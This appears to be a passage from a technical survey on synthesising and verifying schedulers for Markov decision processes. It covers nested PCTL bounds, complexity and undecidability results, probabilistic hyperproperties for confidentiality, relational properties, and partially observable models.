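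The two readings can also differ when *every* scheduler has to satisfy the formula, as in the first section's example of two bounds joined by "or". Checking the whole formula under each scheduler in turn is closely related to synthesis. Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera (2008) point out in *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes* that a formula holds under every scheduler exactly when no scheduler satisfies its negation. The choice of scheduler class therefore matters for both problems.

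### One choice, two nested bounds

Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*, give an example in which each choice affects two nested bounds. There are two working states, $u$ and $v$, and a target. In either working state, action $a$ moves to the other working state with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a state one step away from the target. Action $b$ moves to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a state two steps away from it. At every point of the run, the probability of reaching the target within two steps must be at least 9/16:

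$$\mathsf{P}_{\ge 1}\bigl[\mathsf{G}\;\mathsf{P}_{\ge 9/16}[\mathsf{F}^{\le 2}\,\mathit{target}]\bigr],$$

where $\mathsf{G}$ means "always".

Let an MR scheduler take $a$ with probability $p$ in $u$ and $q$ in $v$. From $u$, either action reaches the target in time with probability 1/2. The scheduler can also succeed by taking $a$, moving to $v$ and reaching the target from there at once with $b$. The total probability is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 p(1-q)$, so the inner bound requires $p(1-q) \ge \tfrac14$ in $u$. By symmetry, it requires $q(1-p) \ge \tfrac14$ in $v$.

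The bound in $u$ favours $a$ in $u$ and $b$ in $v$, while the bound in $v$ favours the opposite. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

$$p(1-p)\cdot q(1-q) \ge \tfrac1{16}.$$

Neither $p(1-p)$ nor $q(1-q)$ can exceed 1/4, so both must equal 1/4, which means $p = q = \tfrac12$. If each bound could have its own scheduler, one MD scheduler could reach 3/4 from $u$ and another could reach 3/4 from $v$. No deterministic scheduler meets both bounds, even with memory. To meet the bound in $u$, it must take $a$ in $u$ and $b$ in $v$, but taking $b$ in $v$ gives only 1/2 from $v$.

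The fair coin is the only memoryless scheduler that works. Bordais and colleagues describe it as the only scheduler that works, but some schedulers with memory also satisfy their inequalities. For example, a scheduler can take $a$ with certainty on the first step and toss a fair coin at every later visit. Its first inner probability is 5/8 and the later ones are 9/16.

The memoryless solution leaves no margin for error. If the scheduler takes $a$ in $u$ with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, the probability from $v$ drops to about 0.561, just below the required 0.5625. *On the Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes* (Kučera and Stražovský, 2005) therefore also studies controllers that still work when their own action probabilities, or those of the model, change by a given amount.

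In another example by Bordais and colleagues, memoryless schedulers fail altogether. From the start state, action $a$ leaves with probability 1/2 and $b$ with probability 1/4, and otherwise the system stays. As long as it is there, two conditions must hold:

- The probability of leaving within two steps is exactly 5/8.
- The probability of leaving on the next step is either at least 1/2 or at most 1/4.

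The second condition rules out randomising. Taking $a$ twice gives 3/4 and taking $b$ twice gives 7/16, but one of each gives 5/8, so the scheduler has to alternate. Without the second condition, an MR scheduler would succeed by taking $a$ with probability $3-\sqrt6$ (about 0.551), which is irrational even though the model and the formula contain only simple fractions.

The linear program of the previous section does not extend to such formulas, because it relies on every mixture of two acceptable schedulers also being acceptable. Both MD schedulers satisfy $\mathsf{P}_{\ge1}[\mathsf{X}\,t_1] \vee \mathsf{P}_{\ge1}[\mathsf{X}\,t_2]$, for example, but a scheduler that tosses a coin to choose between them does not.

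### Finding a memoryless scheduler

For MD schedulers, PCTL synthesis is NP-complete. It is in NP because checking a proposed MD scheduler means evaluating the PCTL formula in a finite Markov chain, which takes polynomial time. *Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer et al., 2004) showed that the problem is NP-hard.

Deciding whether some memoryless scheduler satisfies a branching-time formula is NP-hard, whether or not the scheduler may randomise. A simplified version of a construction by Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues shows this. Take a propositional formula with variables $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, in which "not" applies only to single variables. The MDP first picks a variable $x_i$ at random, and the scheduler then moves to a state "$x_i$ true" or a state "$x_i$ false". In the formula, we replace $x_i$ with "the probability of reaching '$x_i$ false' is 0", and "not $x_i$"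 with the same statement about "$x_i$ true". A scheduler that satisfies the new formula gives an assignment that satisfies the original one. Randomising between the two states does not help, because it makes both statements about $x_i$ false.

*On the Markovian Randomized Strategy of Controller* argues that MR schedulers are worth finding because a random number generator can replace memory, which often makes embedded controllers cheaper. A program can't try every MR scheduler, so Kučera and Stražovský write "a suitable scheduler exists" as a formula about real numbers. The formula has a variable for each action probability and one for each pair of a subformula and a state, which is 1 if the subformula holds in that state and 0 otherwise.

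The equations for the until operator can have several solutions, as in the waiting example of the second section, and only the least is correct. Kučera and Stražovský therefore add the condition that every other solution is at least as large. Because this condition refers to all solutions, the best general algorithm they could apply takes exponential time, so their theorem places the problem in the class EXPTIME. The theorem also covers the case where a hostile environment makes some of the choices.

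Later papers disagree about the bound. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues write that without an environment the same construction places the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory. This is a stronger claim, since EXPTIME contains PSPACE. The 2008 paper by Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera repeats it as proved. Bordais and colleagues traced the claim to its source and found only the proof for EXPTIME. They object that the formula still contains "for every", whereas the known PSPACE algorithm handles only formulas of the form "there are numbers such that". *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* gives both bounds in the same paragraph, citing the 2005 paper for PSPACE and Kučera and Stražovský's later journal version for EXPTIME.

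The objection to the proof is justified, but a short argument shows that the PSPACE bound is correct. We guess which actions have positive probability in each state and which subformulas hold there. For each until formula, these guesses determine the states from which the system can still satisfy it. We set its probability to 0 in all other states, which leaves the equations with only one solution, so the condition about every other solution is unnecessary. The remaining formula has the form that the PSPACE algorithm can handle, and trying all the guesses one after another needs only polynomial memory.

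A much better upper bound would be hard to find, because Brázdil and colleagues show that MR synthesis is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers is at most a given integer. The exact complexity of that problem had long been open when they wrote. Their construction uses bounds on products of action probabilities. For example, it can require three probabilities to satisfy $xy = yz = zx = \tfrac12$, which forces each to be $1/\sqrt2$.

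### Why memory makes the problem undecidable

If schedulers may use the whole history, no algorithm can always decide whether some scheduler satisfies a given PCTL formula. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues prove this for both deterministic and randomised schedulers.

The proof uses simple programs with two unbounded counters. No algorithm can always decide whether such a program has a run that executes its first instruction infinitely often. In the MDP built for the proof, the scheduler's choices encode the instructions and counter values of a run in order, and the formula requires each step to follow from the one before.

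To do this, the formula has to compare numbers of any size. In a simplified version of the construction, the scheduler announces two numbers, $I$ and $J$, by repeating certain actions $I$ and $J$ times. The system then reaches a marked state with probability

$$\tfrac12 + 2^{-(I+4)} - 2^{-(J+4)}.$$

This equals 1/2 if and only if $I = J$, so we can check that the numbers match by testing whether a single probability is exactly 1/2. PCTL can express this test with a lower and an upper bound of 1/2.

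The problem remains undecidable if the scheduler's memory must be finite but can be arbitrarily large. A program can try schedulers with one memory state, then two, then three, and will eventually find one that works if it exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

### When all bounds are 0 or 1

Synthesis is easier for *qualitative* PCTL, in which every bound is 0 or 1. Such formulas can require an event to be possible, impossible or almost certain, but they can't require a probability of 0.95.

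Whether the formula holds under an MR scheduler then depends only on which actions have positive probability in each state. The induced chain is finite, so the probability of eventually reaching a goal is positive exactly when some path leads there, and it is 1 exactly when every state the system can reach before the goal has a path to the goal. Both conditions depend only on which moves are possible, so changing the probabilities without changing which ones are 0 does not affect whether each innermost bound holds. The same argument then applies to the bounds around it, and so on for the whole formula.

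A program can therefore choose a set of actions for each state, give them equal probabilities and evaluate the formula. In the two-action example, it has to try only three sets: $\alpha$ alone, $\beta$ alone and both together. Qualitative synthesis is NP-complete for both MR and MD schedulers.

A scheduler with unlimited memory can induce an infinite chain, where exact probabilities can matter even if all bounds are 0 or 1. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues illustrate this with the formula

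$$\mathsf{P}_{>0}\bigl[\mathsf{G}\,(\neg\mathit{stop} \wedge \mathsf{P}_{>0}[\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{stop}])\bigr],$$

which requires a positive probability that the system never stops although it always could. This is impossible in a finite chain. As long as stopping remains possible, there is some fixed number of steps within which the system stops with at least a certain positive probability. It therefore eventually either stops or loses the possibility of stopping. No MD or MR scheduler can satisfy the formula, and neither can any scheduler with finite memory.

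A scheduler with an unbounded counter can. In their model, the counter goes up with probability 3/4 in each round and down with probability 1/4. The scheduler chooses between a safe option, where "down" just lowers the counter, and a risky one, where "down" stops the system. It takes the risky option only when the counter is at 0. Let $h$ be the probability that the counter ever falls one level below its current value, where falling below 0 means stopping. It either falls at once or first rises and then has to fall two levels, so

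$$h = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 h^2.$$

The smaller solution, 1/3, is the probability that the system stops. The system therefore runs forever with probability 2/3, although a long enough series of falls could always stop it. If up and down were equally likely, the system would stop with probability 1 under the same scheduler.

Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera prove that if some history-dependent scheduler satisfies a qualitative PCTL formula, then so does one that uses finitely many modes and one counter. Whether such a scheduler exists is decidable, unlike the general problem, but deciding it can take exponential time.

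### Formulas with deadlines

Bordais and colleagues restrict the formulas differently, using *window* formulas, in which every temporal operator has a deadline. A *global window* formula requires a window formula to hold at every point of the run, as in the example with $u$ and $v$. Their logic also allows weighted comparisons of probabilities, such as "a good state within five steps is at least twice as likely as a bad one within ten".

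The complexity of synthesis depends on the scheduler class:

| Schedulers | Window formulas | Global window formulas |
|---|---|---|
| MD | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| MR | in PSPACE | in PSPACE |
| Deterministic with memory | PSPACE-complete | decidable, in doubly exponential time |
| General | decidable, with exponential memory | undecidable |

A window formula concerns a fixed number of steps, and a deterministic scheduler has only finitely many plans for those steps. For global window formulas, the algorithm starts with all plans that satisfy the window formula from each state. It then repeatedly deletes any plan that no remaining plan can continue, until there are none left to delete. A suitable scheduler exists exactly when the initial state still has a plan at the end. Bordais and colleagues believe this was the first decidability result for schedulers with unlimited memory and bounds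 other than 0 and 1.

With randomisation, there are infinitely many plans and the deletion may never end. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the first round sets an upper bound of 3/4 on the probability of taking $b$ on the second step. Later rounds lower the bound to 2/3, then 5/8, and so on towards 1/2, which it never reaches. People can work out the limit of 1/2 by hand, but no algorithm can find such limits for every formula. The undecidability proof again uses programs with two counters. The scheduler stores both counter values, $m$ and $n$, in a single action probability, $\tfrac56\cdot 2^{-m}\cdot 3^{-n}$, and the formula checks each update by comparing probabilities.

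Forbidding randomisation made synthesis harder for lists of separate bounds, but it makes the problem decidable for global window formulas. If the window formula has no nested probabilities and no strict inequalities, the deletion procedure can at least detect when no general scheduler works, because it then eventually deletes every plan for the initial state.

### Safety formulas

*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* keeps general schedulers and nested bounds but limits the formulas to a kind of safety requirement. They consist of labels, negated labels, "and", and bounds of the form

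$$\mathsf{P}_{\ge q}[\,\Phi_1\,\mathsf{W}\,(\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2)\,].$$

The operator $\mathsf{W}$ is like $\mathsf{U}$, except that the second condition need never occur if the first holds forever. The fragment, called Continuing PCTL, excludes "or" and the next-step operator. It includes lists of bounds on the probabilities of avoiding various states, and nested requirements such as "with high probability, the system never enters a state from which the risk of an accident is high".

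The scheduler with the lowest accident risk may not satisfy a branching-time formula. In a simplified version of an example in the paper, one action leads with probability 1/2 to permanent safety and with probability 1/2 to a hazardous state, from which the system has an accident half the time. The other leads to permanent safety with probability 2/3 and to an accident with probability 1/3. The first action therefore avoids an accident with probability 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the second. Now suppose that, with probability at least 7/12, the system must stay in states from which it avoids an accident with probability at least 7/12. The hazardous state doesn't qualify, because the system avoids an accident from there with probability only 1/2. The first action therefore keeps the system in qualifying states with probability only 1/2, which is too low. The second does so with probability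 2/3 and meets the requirement.

The paper's algorithm is a form of value iteration. For each state, it stores combinations of probabilities that one scheduler can guarantee simultaneously for all the subformulas, and it builds new combinations from those of the successor states. The resulting controller may randomise, and it keeps in memory the combination it still has to achieve.

In one experiment, a robot crosses a grid with a wall down the middle. The ground is very slippery near the left edge and moderately slippery on the right. The right corridor is the best route for the nested requirement. It has a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe edge than the left corridor, but the robot is less likely to enter a state from which that risk is high.

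Any controller the algorithm finds is correct. The paper proves that the algorithm finds one whenever some scheduler can satisfy the formula with every bound raised slightly. This guarantee does not cover requirements as tight as the one in the example with $u$ and $v$, where no scheduler can stay above 9/16 by a fixed margin. If no suitable scheduler exists, the algorithm runs forever, so it does not show that synthesis for the fragment is decidable. The paper also lists the decidability of full PCTL synthesis with general schedulers as unknown, but the 2006 proof shows that this problem is undecidable, and the paper's own introduction says so.

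## What changes when a specification compares probabilities?

Almost every requirement so far has compared a probability with a fixed number, but some requirements compare probabilities with each other. Confidentiality is the standard example. It requires that a program's output have a distribution that doesn't depend on a secret, but any such distribution will do.

Gerlach and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a program with two threads. One thread counts a secret number $h$ down to 0 and then sets a public variable $l$ to 2. The other only sets $l$ to 1. An attacker can read the final value of $l$.

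Suppose that while both threads have work left, the operating system tosses a coin before each step and runs the counting thread with probability $p$. Each pass through the loop and each assignment counts as one step. The later assignment overwrites the earlier one, so the final value is 1 only if the counting thread finishes before the other thread runs. It needs $h+1$ steps, which gives

$$\Pr(l = 1) = p^{\,h+1}.$$

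With a fair coin, this probability is 1/2 for $h=0$, 1/4 for $h=1$ and 1/16 for $h=3$. Neither thread copies the secret into $l$, but an attacker who can run the program many times with the same secret can estimate the probability and work out $h$.

The program would keep $h$ secret if this probability were the same for every $h$. PCTL can't express this requirement because it compares each probability with a constant and is evaluated at one starting state at a time. Requirements that relate several executions are called hyperproperties, a term Clarkson and Schneider coined around 2010. Those that also involve probabilities are *probabilistic hyperproperties*.

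### HyperPCTL and PHL

HyperPCTL extends PCTL with variables for schedulers and starting states. Ábrahám and colleagues adapted it to MDPs in 2020. A simplified version of their confidentiality requirement is

$$\forall\sigma\;\forall s(\sigma)\;\forall s'(\sigma).\;\;(\mathit{init}_s \wedge \mathit{init}_{s'}) \Rightarrow \mathsf{P}(\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{one}_s) = \mathsf{P}(\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{one}_{s'}),$$

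where *one* marks the states in which the program has ended with $l=1$. We choose a scheduler $\sigma$ and start two independent runs under it, one in $s$ and one in $s'$. The subscript on a label shows which run it refers to. The formula holds if, for every scheduler and every two initial states, both runs are equally likely to end with $l=1$.

Both runs here use the same scheduler. Giving each run its own would change the meaning of the specification. In the two-thread program, one scheduler could always run the counting thread first and the other could always run it last. The outputs would then differ even if both runs had the same secret.

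Separate schedulers make sense when the open choices represent the secret. Ábrahám and colleagues model a careless implementation of RSA encryption in which the time taken to process each key bit depends on its value. An attacker's thread runs alongside and counts until the encryption ends. The scheduler chooses the key bits, so two schedulers stand for two keys, and the attacker's count should have the same distribution under both.

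Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, independently proposed another language, Probabilistic Hyper Logic (PHL). It has variables for schedulers and for individual paths, so a formula can restrict which schedulers are compared. In one example, a car may enter the opposite lane while another car is approaching. To find out whether this increases the risk of an accident, they look for two schedulers that differ only in this action and compare the probability of an accident under each.

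### Why no algorithm can check every formula

Both 2020 papers use probabilistic Büchi automata to prove that their logics are undecidable for general schedulers. Such an automaton reads an infinite word, moves at random after each letter, and accepts the word if the probability of visiting marked states infinitely often is positive. No algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether it accepts any word.

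In the construction by Ábrahám and colleagues, the actions of the MDP are letters, so a scheduler produces a word while the MDP simulates the automaton. An algorithm can easily check whether some scheduler visits marked states infinitely often with positive probability. But a scheduler's choice of letter can depend on the system's earlier random moves, whereas the letters of a word can't depend on the automaton's random moves. HyperPCTL can remove this dependence by requiring separate runs under the same scheduler to always show the same letters, which forces the scheduler to produce a single word.

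### Why the 2020 work used MD schedulers

A finite MDP has finitely many MD schedulers, so the problem becomes decidable if the scheduler variables range only over these. Ábrahám and colleagues adopted this restriction and wrote that their applications need no other schedulers. Dimitrova and colleagues kept general schedulers and developed one method for proving formulas and another for refuting them, but neither method always gives an answer.

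The restriction suits the RSA example. A key is a fixed sequence of bits and the state records the current position in it, so every key corresponds to an MD scheduler. If two keys lead to different timings, there is a real leak regardless of the results under other schedulers.

In another of their applications, the restriction to MD schedulers is essential. The task is to find a procedure that simulates a six-sided die by tossing a fair coin. In each state, an action specifies two next states and a coin toss determines which one follows, so an MD scheduler is a complete procedure. An MR scheduler could also choose its actions at random. If the initial state offers the actions "1 or 2", "3 or 4" and "5 or 6", the scheduler could take each with probability 1/3 and produce a perfect die with a single toss, but nobody could carry out this procedure with only a fair coin.

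In the two-thread program, by contrast, an MD scheduler can leak the secret only by reading it. For example, it can run the counting thread when the counter is at 0 and the other thread when the counter is above 0. The program then ends with $l=1$ if the secret is 0 and with $l=2$ otherwise. An ordinary operating system doesn't read a program's variables to decide which thread to run next.

### Why the 2023 extension used MR schedulers

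In their 2023 extension, AHyperPCTL, Gerlach and colleagues restrict schedulers to MR schedulers that assign the same probabilities to actions in all states with the same available actions. They write that these restrictions make the problem decidable but still leave enough schedulers for their applications.

In the two-thread program, such a scheduler's choice can't depend on the secret, because the same two threads are available whatever the counter's value. If the scheduler is also deterministic, it always picks the same thread when both are available. The program then ends with $l=1$ for every secret or with $l=2$ for every secret, so there is no leak. Under this restriction, only a randomised scheduler reveals the leak, and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 does so.

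AHyperPCTL also has variables for *stutter-schedulers*, which can delay an action after the ordinary scheduler has chosen it. During a delay, the system stays in its current state, and the ordinary scheduler then chooses again. Programmers similarly add delays to defend against timing attacks, padding short computations so that all take equally long.

Suppose we compare the secrets $h_1 < h_2$. In the run that starts with $h_1$, we can make the counting thread idle the first $h_2-h_1$ times the scheduler selects it. With this delay, the program ends with $l=1$ only if the scheduler selects the thread $h_2+1$ times in a row, so it does so with probability $p^{h_2+1}$ for both secrets. This holds for every $p$, so it covers all the schedulers that AHyperPCTL allows here. The experiments in the first section found a suitable delay only for some scheduler.

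The paper's introduction assigns the delay to the other thread, but this would make the leak worse. With a fair coin, the probability of ending with $l=1$ would be 3/4 for secret 0 and 1/4 for secret 1, compared with 1/2 and 1/4 without any delay.

### Relational properties

Many of these applications need only a small part of HyperPCTL. In their 2026 paper, Gerlach and colleagues define *relational properties*, which compare weighted sums of probabilities. For reachability they have the form

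$$\exists \sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_n.\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \cdot \Pr\nolimits_{s_i}^{\sigma_{k_i}}(\lozenge T_i) \;\bowtie\; q.$$

Each term has its own weight $q_i$, starting state $s_i$ and target set $T_i$, and uses the scheduler with index $k_i$. The symbol $\bowtie$ stands for $\ge$, $>$, "equal up to $\varepsilon$" or "differs by more than $\varepsilon$". The definition also allows several comparisons joined by "and", as well as terms for staying in a set or visiting it infinitely often. It covers claims about all schedulers too, because we can check their negations instead.

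A relational property can require that a system is at least twice as likely to reach a target from one state as from another, or that the choice of scheduler hardly affects a probability. In one of the paper's case studies, a robot follows a fixed route along two edges of a grid while a janitor moves about and may block it. The property requires the robot's chance of arriving to be nearly the same for any two ways the janitor could move. This holds if the janitor starts in the robot's target corner, but not if the janitor starts one cell below it.

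Relational properties are easier to check because, once the schedulers are fixed, we can compute each probability separately in the original MDP. HyperPCTL can express requirements that are not relational properties, such as "two runs always visit a given state at the same times". To check this requirement, we have to follow both runs together.

### Which comparisons need coins or memory

Suppose a dispatcher has two rules for assigning a job to one of two servers. Rule $\alpha$ sends it to server 1 with probability 0.8 and to server 2 with probability 0.2. Under rule $\beta$ the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Let $D$ be the probability for server 1 minus the probability for server 2. The MD schedulers give $D=0.6$ and $D=-0.4$. An MR scheduler that chooses $\alpha$ with probability $p$ gives

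$$D = 0.6p - 0.4(1-p) = p - 0.4.$$

With $p=0.4$, both servers are equally likely to get the job. No MD scheduler achieves this, even with a tolerance of 0.1. But MD schedulers are enough to decide whether some scheduler favours server 1, because the maximum of $D$ is 0.6.

Requiring two probabilities to be equal means requiring their difference to be exactly 0, so equality can fail for the same reasons as any other exact value. It may need randomisation, as in the dispatcher example, and sometimes also memory. In the stay-or-go model, only a scheduler with both can make the system as likely to leave the initial state as to stay there for ever. Gerlach and colleagues prove that equality can require both, with or without a tolerance.

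To check an inequality, we only need to find the largest value of a weighted sum $D$. Checking "differs by more than $\varepsilon$" is nearly as simple, because some scheduler satisfies it exactly when the maximum of $D$ is above $\varepsilon$ or the minimum is below $-\varepsilon$.

A claim about all schedulers has the opposite comparison in its negation. If *every* scheduler has to make $x$ and $y$ equal up to $\varepsilon$, a counterexample is a scheduler under which they differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

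| Claim about two probabilities $x$ and $y$ | What we have to look for | Can MD schedulers be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Some scheduler makes them equal up to $\varepsilon$ | a scheduler with $\lvert x-y\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | not in general |
| Some scheduler makes $x$ larger | a scheduler with $x > y$ | yes, under the conditions below |
| Some scheduler makes them differ by more than $\varepsilon$ | a scheduler with $\lvert x-y\rvert > \varepsilon$ | yes, under the conditions below |
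| Every scheduler makes them equal up to $\varepsilon$ | a counterexample with $\lvert x-y\rvert > \varepsilon$ | yes, under the conditions below |
| Every scheduler makes $x$ at least as large as $y$ | a counterexample with $x < y$ | yes, under the conditions below |
| Every scheduler makes them differ by more than $\varepsilon$ | a counterexample with $\lvert x-y\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | not in general |

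To find the extreme values, Gerlach and colleagues turn the weighted sum into an expected reward. The system earns $q_i$ when it first visits $T_i$, and some MD scheduler maximises the total. But this may require a larger model whose states also record the starting state and the targets already visited, in which case the scheduler needs memory in the original MDP. The paper proves that MD schedulers on the original MDP are enough if any one of these conditions holds:

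- Each probability has its own scheduler. We can then maximise or minimise every term separately.
- Probabilities that share a scheduler also share a starting state, and the system can't leave any target once it has entered it. The current state then contains everything the scheduler needs to know.
- Probabilities that share a scheduler have the same target set, and their weights have the same sign. Some MD scheduler maximises the probability of reaching this set from all starting states at once, and another minimises it.

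If the system can leave a target, meeting a specification may require memory, as the errand-running robot from the section on several requirements shows. Suppose the probabilities of visiting $A$ and $B$ must add up to at least 1.5. Each MD scheduler visits only one of the two places, so its sum is 1, and the best MR scheduler reaches about 1.38. A scheduler that runs the errand once and then goes home reaches $1+0.8=1.8$, but it has to remember that it has already run the errand.

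Some claims that alternate between "for every" and "there is" also depend only on extreme values. General schedulers can produce every probability between the minimum and the maximum. The claim "for every first scheduler there is a second that gives the same probability" is therefore true exactly when the interval of probabilities for the first scheduler lies inside the interval for the second. For MD schedulers, we would have to compare the two finite sets of probabilities they can produce.

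### One scheduler, two starting states

An example in the 2026 paper shows that a scheduler may need memory to satisfy a comparison, even with a single target that the system can't leave. In state $s_1$, action $\alpha$ leads to the target $t$ and action $\beta$ leads permanently away from it. State $s_2$ has only one action, which leads to $s_1$. The question is whether some scheduler makes the system more likely to reach $t$ from $s_1$ than from $s_2$.

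If a memoryless scheduler takes $\alpha$ in $s_1$ with probability $p$, the system reaches $t$ with probability $p$ from both starting states, so no memoryless scheduler, randomised or deterministic, can make the two probabilities differ. But a scheduler that remembers where the run began can take $\alpha$ if the run started in $s_1$ and $\beta$ if it started in $s_2$, which makes the probabilities 1 and 0. None of the three conditions holds here, because the two probabilities use the same scheduler but different starting states, and they enter the comparison with opposite signs.

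The claim that every scheduler reaches $t$ with equal probability from both states is therefore true for MD and MR schedulers but false for general ones. A general scheduler can remember its starting state, so it can behave like two separate schedulers. If the formula has a variable for each scheduler, MD schedulers are enough again, because one can take $\alpha$ and the other $\beta$.

This matters for confidentiality, where the starting states often differ only in the secret. Suppose a program deletes the secret $h$ without using it and then runs two threads that set $l$ to 1 and 2. A general scheduler can remember $h$ and use its value to choose the order of the threads, so the program fails the confidentiality requirement although its own code leaks nothing. An MD scheduler can't do this, because the states after the deletion no longer contain $h$. General schedulers are appropriate only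 if whoever controls the scheduling might know the secret.

Gerlach and colleagues found the same difference on existing benchmarks. They checked seven models for the claim that, under every scheduler, the system is at least as likely to reach a target from one given state as from another. The claim was false in all seven models when general schedulers were allowed, but true in four when only MD schedulers were.

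### Comparing how often a system returns to a state

The paper applies the same ideas to visiting a set of states infinitely often. Its example is a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon for processes arranged in a ring. At each step, the scheduler picks a process that has a token, and that process passes the token to its left or right neighbour with equal probability. Tokens that meet merge into one.

The usual requirement is that only one token remains in the end. A protocol with a faulty process that never passes its token on also meets this requirement, but the last token then stays with that process forever. Gerlach and colleagues therefore require that, under every scheduler, neighbouring processes have the same probability of holding a token infinitely often. The correct protocol meets this requirement and the faulty one does not.

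A counterexample to this comparison of two probabilities is a scheduler under which one process keeps receiving a token while its neighbour eventually stops receiving one. This behaviour is a Rabin condition, so in a finite MDP it is enough to consider memoryless deterministic (MD) schedulers.

The paper states a more general theorem, which covers weighted sums of any number of such probabilities as long as those that share a scheduler also share a starting state. Randour's example from the second section, in which the scheduler repeatedly chooses between $a$ and $b$, contradicts it. If the probabilities of visiting $a$ and $b$ infinitely often must add up to 2, a scheduler that flips a fair coin at every choice succeeds, but every MD scheduler reaches a sum of only 1. The proof assumes that an MD scheduler can keep visiting several sets within one end component, which is not always possible.

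### Von Neumann's coin

Von Neumann's method from the first section draws two bits, returns the first if they differ, and otherwise draws again. It is fair if every bit is 0 with the same probability $p$, because the pairs 01 and 10 then both have probability $p(1-p)$. Gerlach and colleagues instead let an adversary choose each bit's probability of being 0, anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61.

The model has five states. The scheduler chooses the bias of the first bit in one state and the bias of the second bit in two others, one for when the first bit was 0 and one for when it was 1. The remaining two states represent the results 01 and 10. Each choice is between two actions. One makes the next bit 0 with probability 0.59, and the other with probability 0.61. The scheduler must randomise to get a probability between these values. For example, choosing each action with probability 0.5 makes the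 next bit 0 with probability 0.6.

Let $p$ be the probability that the first bit is 0, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities that the second bit is 0 after a 0 and after a 1. The probability of returning 0 minus the probability of returning 1 is then

$$D = \frac{p(1-r_0) - (1-p)\,r_1}{p(1-r_0) + (1-p)\,r_1}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the two bits differ, so it accounts for the failed attempts. There are eight MD schedulers, four of which are:

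| $p$ | $r_0$ | $r_1$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.042 |
| 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.025 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.017 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |

The other four swap 0.59 and 0.61, which reverses the sign of $D$. The method is therefore not exactly fair under every scheduler, but the probabilities of the two results never differ by more than about 0.042. Accordingly, the tool of Gerlach and colleagues rejects the claim that every scheduler makes both results equally likely, but accepts it with a tolerance of 0.1.

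These verdicts hold for every bias in the interval, although the calculation used only the two ends. A scheduler is a counterexample to fairness if $\lvert D\rvert > \varepsilon$, so only the largest and smallest values of $D$ matter. MD schedulers attain both extremes because the second of the three conditions holds: the two results are compared under the same scheduler and from the same starting state, and the procedure stops once it has a result. If a scheduler randomises in one of the three states, $D$ becomes a weighted average of its values for the two actions, as in the calculation for a single probability in the second section.

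If we instead ask whether some choice of biases gives $D = 0.01$ exactly, checking only the eight MD schedulers gives the wrong answer, because none of them produces this value. An MR scheduler does, since $D$ varies continuously with the scheduler's probabilities.

The paper also generalises the method to $2N$ bits. The procedure returns the first bit if the draw contains equally many zeros and ones, and otherwise starts again. An adversary then has more opportunities to influence the result. According to the paper's text, the tolerance of 0.1 is still enough for 20 bits, but its table of results shows that it is not. A direct calculation confirms the table. Suppose the first bit is 0 with probability 0.61. If it is 0, the adversary uses 0.59 for all remaining bits, which makes equal numbers more likely. If it is 1, the adversary uses 0.61, except for 0.59 when the last bit has to be 0 to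 make the numbers equal. This gives $D \approx 0.108$.

Gerlach and colleagues also study two procedures that produce a fair die from fair coins. They again restrict the probability of a 0 to between 0.59 and 0.61, but now look for biases that make the six faces nearly equally likely. The scheduler has to balance the probabilities instead of driving them apart, so the guarantee for MD schedulers no longer applies. With general schedulers, the fast dice roller can keep the probabilities of neighbouring faces within 0.13 of each other, while the older Knuth–Yao procedure needs a tolerance of 0.15.

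## What changes when the controller cannot see the whole state?

Every scheduler so far could observe the system's current state, but real controllers often can't. A robot's camera covers only its surroundings, and a program on one computer can't read the variables of a program on another. Under such limits, MD schedulers may not be enough even to satisfy a bound on a single reachability probability.

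A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) is an MDP with a finite set $Z$ of observations and a function $O: S \to Z$ that gives the observation the controller receives in each state. States with the same observation must have the same available actions, because otherwise the controller could tell them apart. A scheduler for a POMDP must make the same choice after any two histories with the same sequence of observations and actions. A memoryless scheduler uses only the latest observation, so it has one distribution over actions for each observation instead of one for each state. For POMDPs, "MD" and "MR" refer to memoryless schedulers of this kind.

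### Two cells that look alike

Suppose a corridor has three cells, with the goal in the middle. A robot starts in the left or the right cell with probability 1/2 each, and its sensor gives the same reading in both. It can try to move left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall.

| Scheduler | Reaches the goal | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always move right (MD) | 0.5 | infinite |
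| Toss a fair coin at every step (MR) | 1 | 2 |
| Move right, then left if necessary (one bit of memory) | 1 | 1.5 |

An MD scheduler has to choose the same direction in both cells, so from one of them it pushes against the wall for ever. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin before each move, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 from either cell, and it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. A robot with memory needs at most two moves, because if it tries moving right and does not reach the goal, it must be in the right cell and can then move left.

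The proof that MD schedulers are sufficient removed random choices one state at a time while keeping the choices in all other states fixed. That is impossible here, because a memoryless scheduler must use the same probabilities in states that look the same. Randomising can therefore give a higher probability of success than any MD scheduler. For example, suppose a robot must take action $a$ in one state and $b$ in the next, the two states look the same, and any mistake leads to a dead end. If it takes $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise, it succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 0 for both MD schedulers and 1/4 for a fair coin.

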